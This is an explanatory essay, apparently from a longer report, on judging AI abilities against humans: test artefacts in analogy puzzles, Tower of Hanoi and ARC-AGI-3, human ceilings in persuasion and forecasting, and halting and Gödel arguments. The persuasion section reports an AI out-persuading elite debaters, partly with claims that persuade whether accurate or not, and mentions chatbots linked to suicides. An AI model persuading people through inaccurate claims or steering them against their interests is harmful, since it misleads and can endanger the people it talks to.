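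Lewis and Mitchell replied that people can see which letter follows *b* without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. They had also tested whether the models could find the next or previous letter in the strange alphabets. GPT-4 did so 97% to 100% of the time but still failed at the analogies. Millière and Rathkopf side more with Webb. They say people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but can easily look back at the alphabet. This argument is strongest for puzzles that skip letters and less convincing for those that need only the next letter, which GPT-4 could find.

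Counting also can't explain Lewis and Mitchell's other results. They gave people and models grids of digits with one entry missing. When the gap was always in the bottom right-hand corner, GPT-4 scored 81% and people 72%. When it could be anywhere, people scored 77% and GPT-4 fell to 48%, although it could say where the gap was in all nine cases. The models had apparently learned something narrower than the general rule. GPT-4's scores are no guide to current models, but in 2024 the sceptics had the stronger argument, because Webb and colleagues had found a plausible explanation for only one of the several ways the models failed.

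### Too little room to work

Millière and Rathkopf's second type of auxiliary factor is a limit on how much computation a model can do before it answers. A student can face a similar limit when she can't solve a problem in her head but can solve it at once with pen and paper.

For one version of the limit there is a proof. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produces each token by sending its input once through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. The number of steps it can carry out one after another is therefore fixed, however long the problem is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer which must answer immediately cannot solve some problems that need many successive steps, such as deciding whether any chain of roads connects two towns on a map of any size. (The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about computational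 complexity.)

This is a principled limit, not an anthropocentric one, but it applies only to a transformer that answers immediately. If the model writes down intermediate steps, each new token brings another forward pass that can build on the earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that this increases what a transformer can compute. Today's leading models routinely work this way, so we can infer little about their abilities from the proof. But the proof is a reason to distrust tests that don't let a model write down intermediate steps.

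A model can work through steps without putting them into words. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. With no retraining and no change to the question, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

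A model can write out only a limited number of steps. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed as puzzles grew larger. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Some critics objected in published replies that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits.

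This objection works when a model runs out of tokens before it can write out every move. To move *n* disks in the Tower of Hanoi, one has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose a model can write 64,000 tokens and needs ten for each move. It could write out the 4,095 moves for twelve disks, which take 40,950 tokens, but not the 8,191 moves for thirteen, which take 81,910. Failing at thirteen disks would then show nothing about whether the model understands the puzzle. Eight disks take only 255 moves, so the limit would not explain a failure there unless the model had used up most of its tokens before starting to answer.

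Even without an output limit, a small chance of error on each move makes long puzzles hard to finish. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks about 77% of the time, with ten disks 36% of the time and with twelve disks less than 2% of the time. Its skill at choosing a move would be the same throughout, but a graph of its scores would look like a sudden collapse. Asking instead for a short program that prints the moves would test whether the model knows the method, but not whether it can carry out thousands of steps without a mistake. Someone who wants to leave an AI in charge of a long job needs to know both.

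### The same model at 70% and 100%

The clearest recent case involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. ARC Prize, an organisation that François Chollet co-founded, produced the test. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This was puzzling because the model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but the software deleted the oldest part of this record once it became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3%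 to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

OpenAI wanted a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software designed for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted one uses the developer's own method of preserving the model's reasoning. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

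More detailed results for its predecessor suggest that memory caused most of the gap. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the predecessor scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on its reasoning effort setting. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Extra reasoning seems to have helped mainly when the model had to reconstruct what it had forgotten.

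Some researchers objected that GPT-6 Astra's top score depended on proprietary software that rival developers could not use, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. This objection matters more for ranking companies than for deciding what the model can do. Rivals have also since done nearly as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists best scores of 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

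People remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapted setup is fairer for comparing a model's learning with theirs. The standard setup also tests whether a model can tell what it will need to know later and write it down. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do this. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 70.3% is evidence that it is not yet very good at this, but not that it can't learn the games.

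### When an excuse is a good one

Anyone can use this kind of argument to defend a model that lacks the ability being tested. If the model fails, the defender can blame the prompt, and if a better prompt doesn't help, the model's memory or the output limit. Defining ability as "competence under ideal conditions" allows this defense, because nobody has said how much help the ideal conditions may include. If the prompt could include the answer, almost any model would count as competent at almost anything.

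To show that an auxiliary factor is real, a defender should change only that factor and see whether the score rises. The change must not reveal the solution, and it should be of little use to a system that lacks the ability. Pen and paper, for example, won't help a student who has never learned algebra. OpenAI's experiment meets this standard fairly well, since remembering one's own reasoning helps only if the reasoning was good. The experiment by Webb and colleagues does less well because it changed two things at once. Without such an experiment, the failure should count as evidence against the ability, though weaker evidence if the test made demands that nobody has checked.

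Researchers can sometimes look for the ability inside the model. They have to do this for Millière and Rathkopf's third auxiliary factor, mechanistic interference, in which one process in a network disrupts another. For example, small transformers trained on clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 = 2) first memorise their examples and then develop a general method. For a while the network does badly on new sums even though it already has the general method, because the memorised answers interfere. Its scores improve once training has removed those answers.

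Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, looked for a hidden ability in larger models. The task was to continue a pattern of arbitrary words in which the third word repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). After one example of the ABA pattern, Google's small Gemma 2-2B model got 17% right, and after ten it got 99%. Wessel recorded the activity of certain components while the model processed ten examples. Copying that activity into the same components while the model processed only one example raised its accuracy to 88%.

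Part of that rise could have come from copying the answer itself into the model, since copying only the components that retrieve the final word raised accuracy to 67%. Wessel therefore ran another test, copying only the components that work out the rule, from examples that used entirely different words. Llama 3.1 8B, which got 60% right after one example without help, reached 83%, the same as when the words matched. Those components could not have supplied the answer, because it had not appeared in the examples they came from. The model evidently already had working components for following the rule, but one example had not activated them strongly enough. Wessel notes that the task is simple and that the result may not extend to richer kinds of reasoning.

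This is about the best evidence there can be for a hidden ability, but getting it requires access to the inside of a model. Hidden abilities matter most to people who want to know what AI may soon do, because somebody may remove the obstacle without building a better model, as OpenAI did by changing two settings. A customer whose software can't remove the obstacle faces the same failure whether or not the model has the ability.

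### Success by another method

Mechanistic chauvinism is the opposite problem, in which the model passes the test but the critic objects to its method. Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. A system that had memorised an enormous list of sums would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum missing from the list. A network that had learned a general procedure would be competent, even if no human adds that way. Millière and Rathkopf think critics should judge a method by how general and flexible it is, not by how closely it resembles ours.

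A strange method can still be a good reason for suspicion. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. That method is fine for a box, but the same models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 trials and didn't get any laundry into the washing machine. Someone who had noticed the unused fingers could have predicted trouble with dishes and laundry. Objecting to a strange method is fair when it leads to a prediction like this, but it becomes chauvinism if the critic keeps objecting after the model has handled the dishes and laundry too.

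GPT-6 Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the other case. The model invented a shorthand for the games, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Few people would play that way, but the method worked on game after game that the model had not seen before.

### Humans as the yardstick

Chollet has defended human-centred tests since 2019, when he introduced the first ARC benchmark. He argued that a measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks, and that tasks relevant to humans are the only range anyone can yet assess meaningfully. He wanted to measure "skill acquisition efficiency" (quoted in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). ARC Prize accordingly defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because this definition compares AI with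 people, measuring human performance is hardly a bias.

Millière and Rathkopf consider a stronger objection to their view. Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and models learn from human text, so perhaps human cognition is the only proper standard. They answer that researchers have to start from human abilities but should treat them as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions that every mind must meet. They also warn against building the physical details of brains into the definition of an ability. If understanding requires neurons by definition, no computer can understand anything, whatever experiments show.

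Their position is compatible with Chollet's, because ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how few actions it needs and leaves it free to choose its method. But a comparison with humans also has to represent human performance accurately. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48%, although ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all of the games makes 100% sound like an ordinary human score. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it, so people who got stuck did not affect it. A critic who compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with a supposed human score of 100% would be exaggerating what people can usually do, a mistake Buckner found in research on chimpanzees.

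## Whether the best humans are near the ceiling in persuasion and forecasting

A computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs have kept improving since, so the best human players must have been well short of the best possible play. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most work is not like chess. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect the best people to keep up with AI in persuasion and forecasting.

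### The prediction and the reasons for it

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The comparison is with trained people, "particularly teams of humans", and especially teams with simple automated tools. They did not define "meaningfully" and gave no date in the passage. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, took the prediction to cover at least a decade. They bet against it, giving a 60% chance that AI would outperform most trained forecasters by the end of November 2026.

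No forecaster could predict every part of an outcome from the information available. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting mistakes "irreducible error", and they think the best people already make few other mistakes in forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list three limits on human ability: computation in chess, intrinsic limits in writing, and missing knowledge in medical research. A faster computer helps a great deal with chess, but much less with finding out whether a drug works if nobody has run the trial.

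They also reject the idea that biology sets the level of human ability. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains that people owe their power to their mastery of tools, and that AI is one of those tools. Better polling and better training improve human forecasts, so this level can rise over time. But they think forecasting involves fairly simple calculations, and that a trained team with modest software can already extract almost all the useful information from the data.

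Critics replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had mistaken the limit of human ability for a natural limit. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". It argues that the same reasoning would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits in 1980, the best individual forecasters in 2010, and teams of such forecasters working without software in 2020. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds the example of predicting protein structures, where human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%.

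This history is a good reason to doubt claims that the current record will never be broken. It doesn't show how much records can still improve, because they also keep being broken, by smaller and smaller amounts, in sports where athletes are close to the body's limits. The AI Futures Project itself thinks forecasting may be fairly near its limit. Its stronger point is that Narayanan and Kapoor never measured the irreducible error, which they believe people have almost reached.

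The argument about tools has a different weakness. If the human team may use the best available AI, AI can beat the team only when the people make the AI's answers worse, which does happen. The former chess champion Garry Kasparov maintained until at least 2017 that a person with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone, although according to *AI is Not Normal Technology* the person had stopped adding anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess. But they mention only "simple automated tools" in their prediction, so experiments can test it.

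### Champion debaters against a chatbot

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities have tested AI against skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

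The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The best four in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did, and none of the human groups came close:

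| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

An average can hide an exceptional individual, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was. None of the 318 estimates was above the figure for AI.

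They then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters, who practised for eight hours against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. They moved people 9.7 points, the best human result in the study, but AI was still 4.1 points ahead. The improvement from coaching was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

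The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

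In this kind of contest, people were far below the ceiling because of how fast a person can think and type. Narayanan and Kapoor had named speed as the weakness that lets computers win at chess, and it matters in written argument too. Without its speed advantage, the AI was no better than a very good debater. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that human skill is hard to improve on, although it doesn't rule out that later models will argue better with the same number of words.

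The people in these experiments also lacked some of the help that the prediction allows. Each worked alone, could not paste in prepared text, and could not start typing until the other person had replied. A team with a well-organised file of facts would presumably have made more claims in 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that everyone was talking to a stranger by text. A friend or a trusted doctor might do better than either the debaters or the AI.

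When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Whether anyone acted against their own interest

The prediction was about getting people to *act* against their own interest, and people can change their opinion about a policy without giving anything up. The fourth experiment came closer to testing this. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants had a new bonus to divide, neither effect was detectable.

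Narayanan and Kapoor had already addressed this kind of evidence. In a passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they discuss an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity. They noted that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such a test doesn't necessarily show that an AI could talk anyone into something dangerous. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus, since a person who gives 50 pence to help children may be doing what they want with the money.

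*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that chatbots have already been linked to several suicides. If the chatbots contributed to those deaths, they led people to act against their most basic interests. But the prediction compares AI with trained humans, and human manipulators have also led people to do terrible things, so individual cases don't show whether AI or humans are more effective.

Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction about persuasion is therefore still untested, because nobody has compared AI with trained humans at getting people to do things that are clearly bad for them. Researchers can't ethically try to persuade participants to do themselves serious harm, but they could have an AI compete against experienced salespeople in a game where following the persuader's advice costs players part of their pay. The more general idea, that skilled people are close to the limit of persuasion,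 has done badly in every test conducted by text with the AI at full speed.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasts are easier to compare, because we eventually find out what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Somebody who gives an 80% chance of rain scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

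The Brier score also makes it possible to say what irreducible uncertainty is. Suppose that, on all the information anyone could have, a certain kind of event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 70% scores 0.09 when it happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, which averages out at

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible average Brier score is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22, and one who says 90% averages 0.25. The best possible average is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true chance, and a forecaster who says *q* instead adds (*p* − *q*)² to it. A better forecaster can reduce only this added error.

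Nobody knows *p*, so a score of 0.22 could come from someone who is almost perfect on very uncertain events, or from someone who is rather poor on events that a better forecaster could have predicted. To tell which, we have to see whether anyone else can do better on the same questions, because the best human scores alone don't show it.

What counts as irreducible uncertainty also depends on the information available. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the question, which better reasoning about the earlier ones could not have done. A machine might beat people by reasoning better about the same facts or by finding facts that people had no time to look for. The *p* in the formula limits only the first kind of improvement.

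### Level with the superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have done much better than others in forecasting competitions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. ForecastBench, the institute's test, combines "dataset questions", generated automatically from data series such as share prices, with "market questions", taken from sites where people bet on or forecast events. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time any AI had done so.

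"Statistically indistinguishable" means the data are not good enough to show a difference, which is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as big as the observed one would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure is about 15%, so a real gap is more plausible there. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions.

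*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, mainly objects that the human forecasters stopped competing two years ago. In July 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. Randomised trials have found that teams outperform individuals. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. It also matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they said "particularly teams", while ForecastBench compares AI with the median of people who worked mostly by themselves.

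Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI, the markets and superforecasters on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Fed cut rates. Forecasting 100% instead of 90% improved the Brier score for that decision by 0.01, but would have worsened it by 0.19 had the Fed not cut. It would take many such decisions to tell whether the superforecasters had better judgement or were lucky.

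Live competitions also don't clearly separate the best human forecasters from the best AIs. The Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions a season. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that in spring 2026 humans took the top two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer Cup, the same AI was 40th, and only two of the ten best humans from spring were still in the top ten. Alexander concluded that the best people and the best machines were too close to tell apart, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

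The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That round would remove the objection to the old baseline, but it would test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it only if the superforecasters worked in teams.

### Copying the market price

For its market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which is itself a forecast. If a contract that pays £1 when an event happens costs 36 pence, the traders are in effect giving the event a 36% chance. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore do well by copying the price. In *The Copier Line* (August 2026), an analyst who writes as Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse.

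No entry did demonstrably better than the market. In 527 tests, a few entries will look better through luck alone, and after a standard correction for this, none still did. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have since resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

The comparison is slightly unfair to forecasters, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, and the price they saw was ten days older. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than copying it would have. ForecastBench's own basic models show how this happens. On average, their adjustments to the price made the forecast worse. On an index where always forecasting 50% earns 50, they score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored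 70.9 by repeating it unchanged.

So Cassi's system matched the superforecasters partly because both started from the same good forecast. Ren and Khoja's bet required AI to beat either the superforecasters or the main forecasting platforms. By August 2026, ForecastBench results had not clearly shown AI beating either one.

Almost nobody beats market prices, but they can still fall short of the best possible forecast, because traders, superforecasters and AI systems read much the same news and may all overlook the same things. Alexander also met a company founder who said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange. If that is right, many of the exchange's prices were wrong. Alexander suggests that the AI's advantage was speed and diligence more than superior judgement. A person might spend hours finding one mispriced bet, while the AI could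 check hundreds of markets a week. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easy money.

### What chaos does to a forecast

In some systems, even a tiny error in measuring the present grows until it ruins the forecast. Physicists call such systems chaotic, and the weather is the standard example. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, then after 20 days it has doubled ten times and is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large as at the start.

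Now suppose that somebody replaces all the instruments with ones a thousand times more accurate. The new error starts out a thousand times smaller, and after about 20 days it has grown to the size at which the old one began. From then on it grows just as the old one did. A thousandfold improvement in measurement has therefore bought about 20 extra days of useful forecasts. A millionfold improvement buys about 40. If the error doubles every *d* days, measuring *k* times more accurately gains

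*d* × log₂ *k*

days. Each further 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement, and the instruments soon become impossible to build.

This is a principled limit because it follows from how fast errors grow and how accurately anyone can measure. It applies to a superintelligence as much as to a weather forecaster, and it would remain even if their equations were exactly right. Ren and Khoja give a 70% chance that AI will be able to build 30-day deterministic weather models by 2050. If detailed forecasts are now useful for about ten days and errors double every two days, extending them to 30 days would take measurements about a thousand times more accurate than today's, unless much of the present error comes from faults in the models.

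Chaos limits the prediction of details, but much else stays predictable. It is easy to predict that London will be warmer in July than in January, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a particular afternoon next July. Many political questions are more like the one about temperature. Forecasters also make mistakes unrelated to chaos, such as misreading a poll or forgetting a relevant precedent, and a better forecaster could avoid these.

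Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, thinks that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. If he is right, irreducible uncertainty leaves little room for anyone to forecast better. But calculating a limit for elections, as one can for the weather, would require knowing how fast small differences grow in politics. Reeves relies instead on a comparison of forecasting methods.

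### How much room there is at the top

Reeves and his colleagues published *Prediction Without Markets* in 2010, when people had high hopes for prediction markets. They compared the markets with simple statistical models on American football, baseball and the takings of Hollywood films. The markets were better, but only just. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026), Reeves concludes that in the next couple of years AI will become slightly superhuman at forecasting and no more. (He leaves open what a real superintelligence might do.)

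Reeves doesn't take this as support for Narayanan and Kapoor's general view, because he expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things and regards forecasting as an exception. He thinks using forecasting to test whether superintelligence matters is like pointing out that AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He accepts persuasion as a reasonable test, though in July he was not convinced that AI had already passed it.

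Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that Reeves may be right, but he put the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. His main objection was to using sports as the test. Sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since nobody would watch a game with a certain winner. The markets' seemingly tiny lead over the simple model was half as large as the gain from knowing the two teams' win-loss records.

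Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated this. They looked separately at football games between a winning team and a losing one, and the markets' advantage was still small. Alexander answers with figures from geopolitics. In sport, good forecasters' Brier scores are 0.04 better than the score from always saying 50%. The professionals at Metaculus, who mostly answer questions about world events, beat that baseline by 0.13, about three times as much as the sports results would suggest was possible. This is a good reason not to apply the sports results to politics, but it doesn't show how much AI could improve on the professionals.

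To estimate that, Alexander asks how large earlier advances were and supposes that AI will bring one more of the same size. He uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35, and perfect foresight scores 100. The best human team, a group called Samotsvety, scores somewhere between 40 and 50. He then imagines a market that says 50% about an event that will in fact happen, and works out how confident the best possible AI would be on average:

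| If AI's lead over the best humans is as large as | Highest possible score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| the lead of prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| the lead of chess programs over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

A rise from 50% to 54% is a bigger gain than the averages suggest, although Alexander half apologises for it. Suppose an AI takes many questions to which the market gives a 50% chance, and correctly divides them into two equal groups, one with a 64% chance and the other with a 36% chance. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group and 36% from the second, so the AI's average confidence in them is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. The highest estimate, 62%, corresponds in the same way to telling a 75% chance from a 25% chance when the market gives both a 50% chance,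 an ability for which a government or an investor would pay a good deal.

The estimates are rough, as Alexander says. Samotsvety's score comes from the group's own account of its record, and one of Alexander's reviewers thought 40 was more realistic than 50. Some of the conversions between scales are guesses. The comparison with chess is the most doubtful, because chess players can see the whole board, while forecasters may have to predict the decision of a minister who has not yet made up her mind. More fundamentally, the size of past advances is evidence of how fast forecasting has improved, but only indirect evidence of where improvement must stop.

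How close the best forecasters are to the ceiling probably also depends on the question. Alexander contrasts a football game with the question of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He suggests that someone who thoroughly understood both AI and economics might answer the second with near certainty, because the uncertainty comes more from poor understanding than from chance. He may be too optimistic, since governments could pass laws that change the outcome. But his example shows why a single figure for the ceiling in forecasting would mean little without a list of the questions it covers.

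Some ceiling certainly exists. Alexander points out that forecasting questions could include quantum events, which are unpredictable even in principle, so no forecaster will ever get a perfect score on everything. The best humans are certainly at least slightly below the ceiling, if only because they have bad days. How far below is an empirical question. We can't infer the distance from people's difficulty imagining a better forecaster, or from the fact that there was no evolutionary pressure to produce a perfect one.

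Alexander expects one or two more years of results to settle the matter. If an AI clearly beats teams of superforecasters and the market on new questions, the ceiling must be at least as high as the AI's score. If AI systems level off near the best human teams, the result would be less informative. The ceiling may be close, or the systems may have stopped there because they learn from the same news, prices and human forecasts. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give the AI information that the human teams never had and see whether its score improves.

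## Mathematical proofs offered as limits on AI

Mathematicians have proved that no computer can do certain tasks. A proof is the best support a claim about AI's limits can have, but anyone who uses one still has to check whether the theorem covers a narrower task than the one under discussion and whether it also applies to people. If it applies to people, it gives no reason to expect machines to fall short of us.

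### One program to judge all the others

A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while a program that keeps adding one to a number runs forever. Programmers would like a tool that could determine whether any given program will stop, because endless loops are a common fault in software. Computer scientists call this task the halting problem, and work that Turing published in 1936 shows that no tool can get it right for every program.

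The proof starts by supposing that someone has built the tool. Call it Judge. Given the text of any program, and any input for that program, Judge always finishes and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". It is then easy to write a second program, Spoiler, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

1. Run Judge to find out whether P would stop if its input were its own text.
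2. If Judge outputs "stops", loop forever.
3. If Judge outputs "runs forever", stop.

When Spoiler runs on its own text, it loops forever if Judge outputs "stops" and stops if Judge outputs "runs forever". Judge is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program and every input. It doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes outputs "don't know" and is otherwise never wrong. Such a checker could run each program for a billion steps and output "stops" for those that finish. It could output "runs forever" for any program that returned to exactly the same state as before, since that program would then repeat itself forever. Engineers can keep adding methods like these to settle more cases, though the theorem guarantees that some cases will always remain unsettled.

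A machine with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of states, so a program that never stops must eventually return to an earlier one. In principle, one could therefore find out whether any program on that machine stops by running it until it either stops or repeats a state. In practice, the wait would be far too long, because even 300 bits of memory have 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

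People do not seem to be any better at this. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A beginner could write a program that tries every combination and stops if it finds a solution. Anyone who could always tell whether a program stops would have known at once whether Fermat was right, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the theorem. Turing's proof applies to people only if some program could reproduce their judgements, but nobody has produced any evidence that a person could do Judge's job.

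### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could prove that people have an advantage over machines. He published the argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Their argument depends on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a program to list everything that follows from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent formal system F that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F did prove G, F could also prove that this proof exists. That is the opposite of G, so F would be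 inconsistent. Since F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and so G is true.

Lucas's argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine is a complete model of a human mathematician, so that a formal system F contains exactly the statements of arithmetic that she could ever prove.
2. She is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. F therefore cannot prove its own Gödel statement, G.
4. She can see that G is true.

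She can now establish something that F does not contain, which contradicts the first step. Since the same argument works for any machine, Lucas concluded that no machine can be a complete model of her.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out the flaw in the fourth step in 1960, when Lucas had presented the argument but not yet published it. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F contains everything she can prove, and Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If F is a model of her, she cannot prove that F is consistent either. She can do better than F only if she has knowledge of her own consistency that no machine could have, which is what Lucas was trying to prove.

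Even good mathematicians may not be consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent many years on a system meant to put arithmetic on a secure basis. The second volume of his work on it was at the printer in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that his axioms led to a contradiction.

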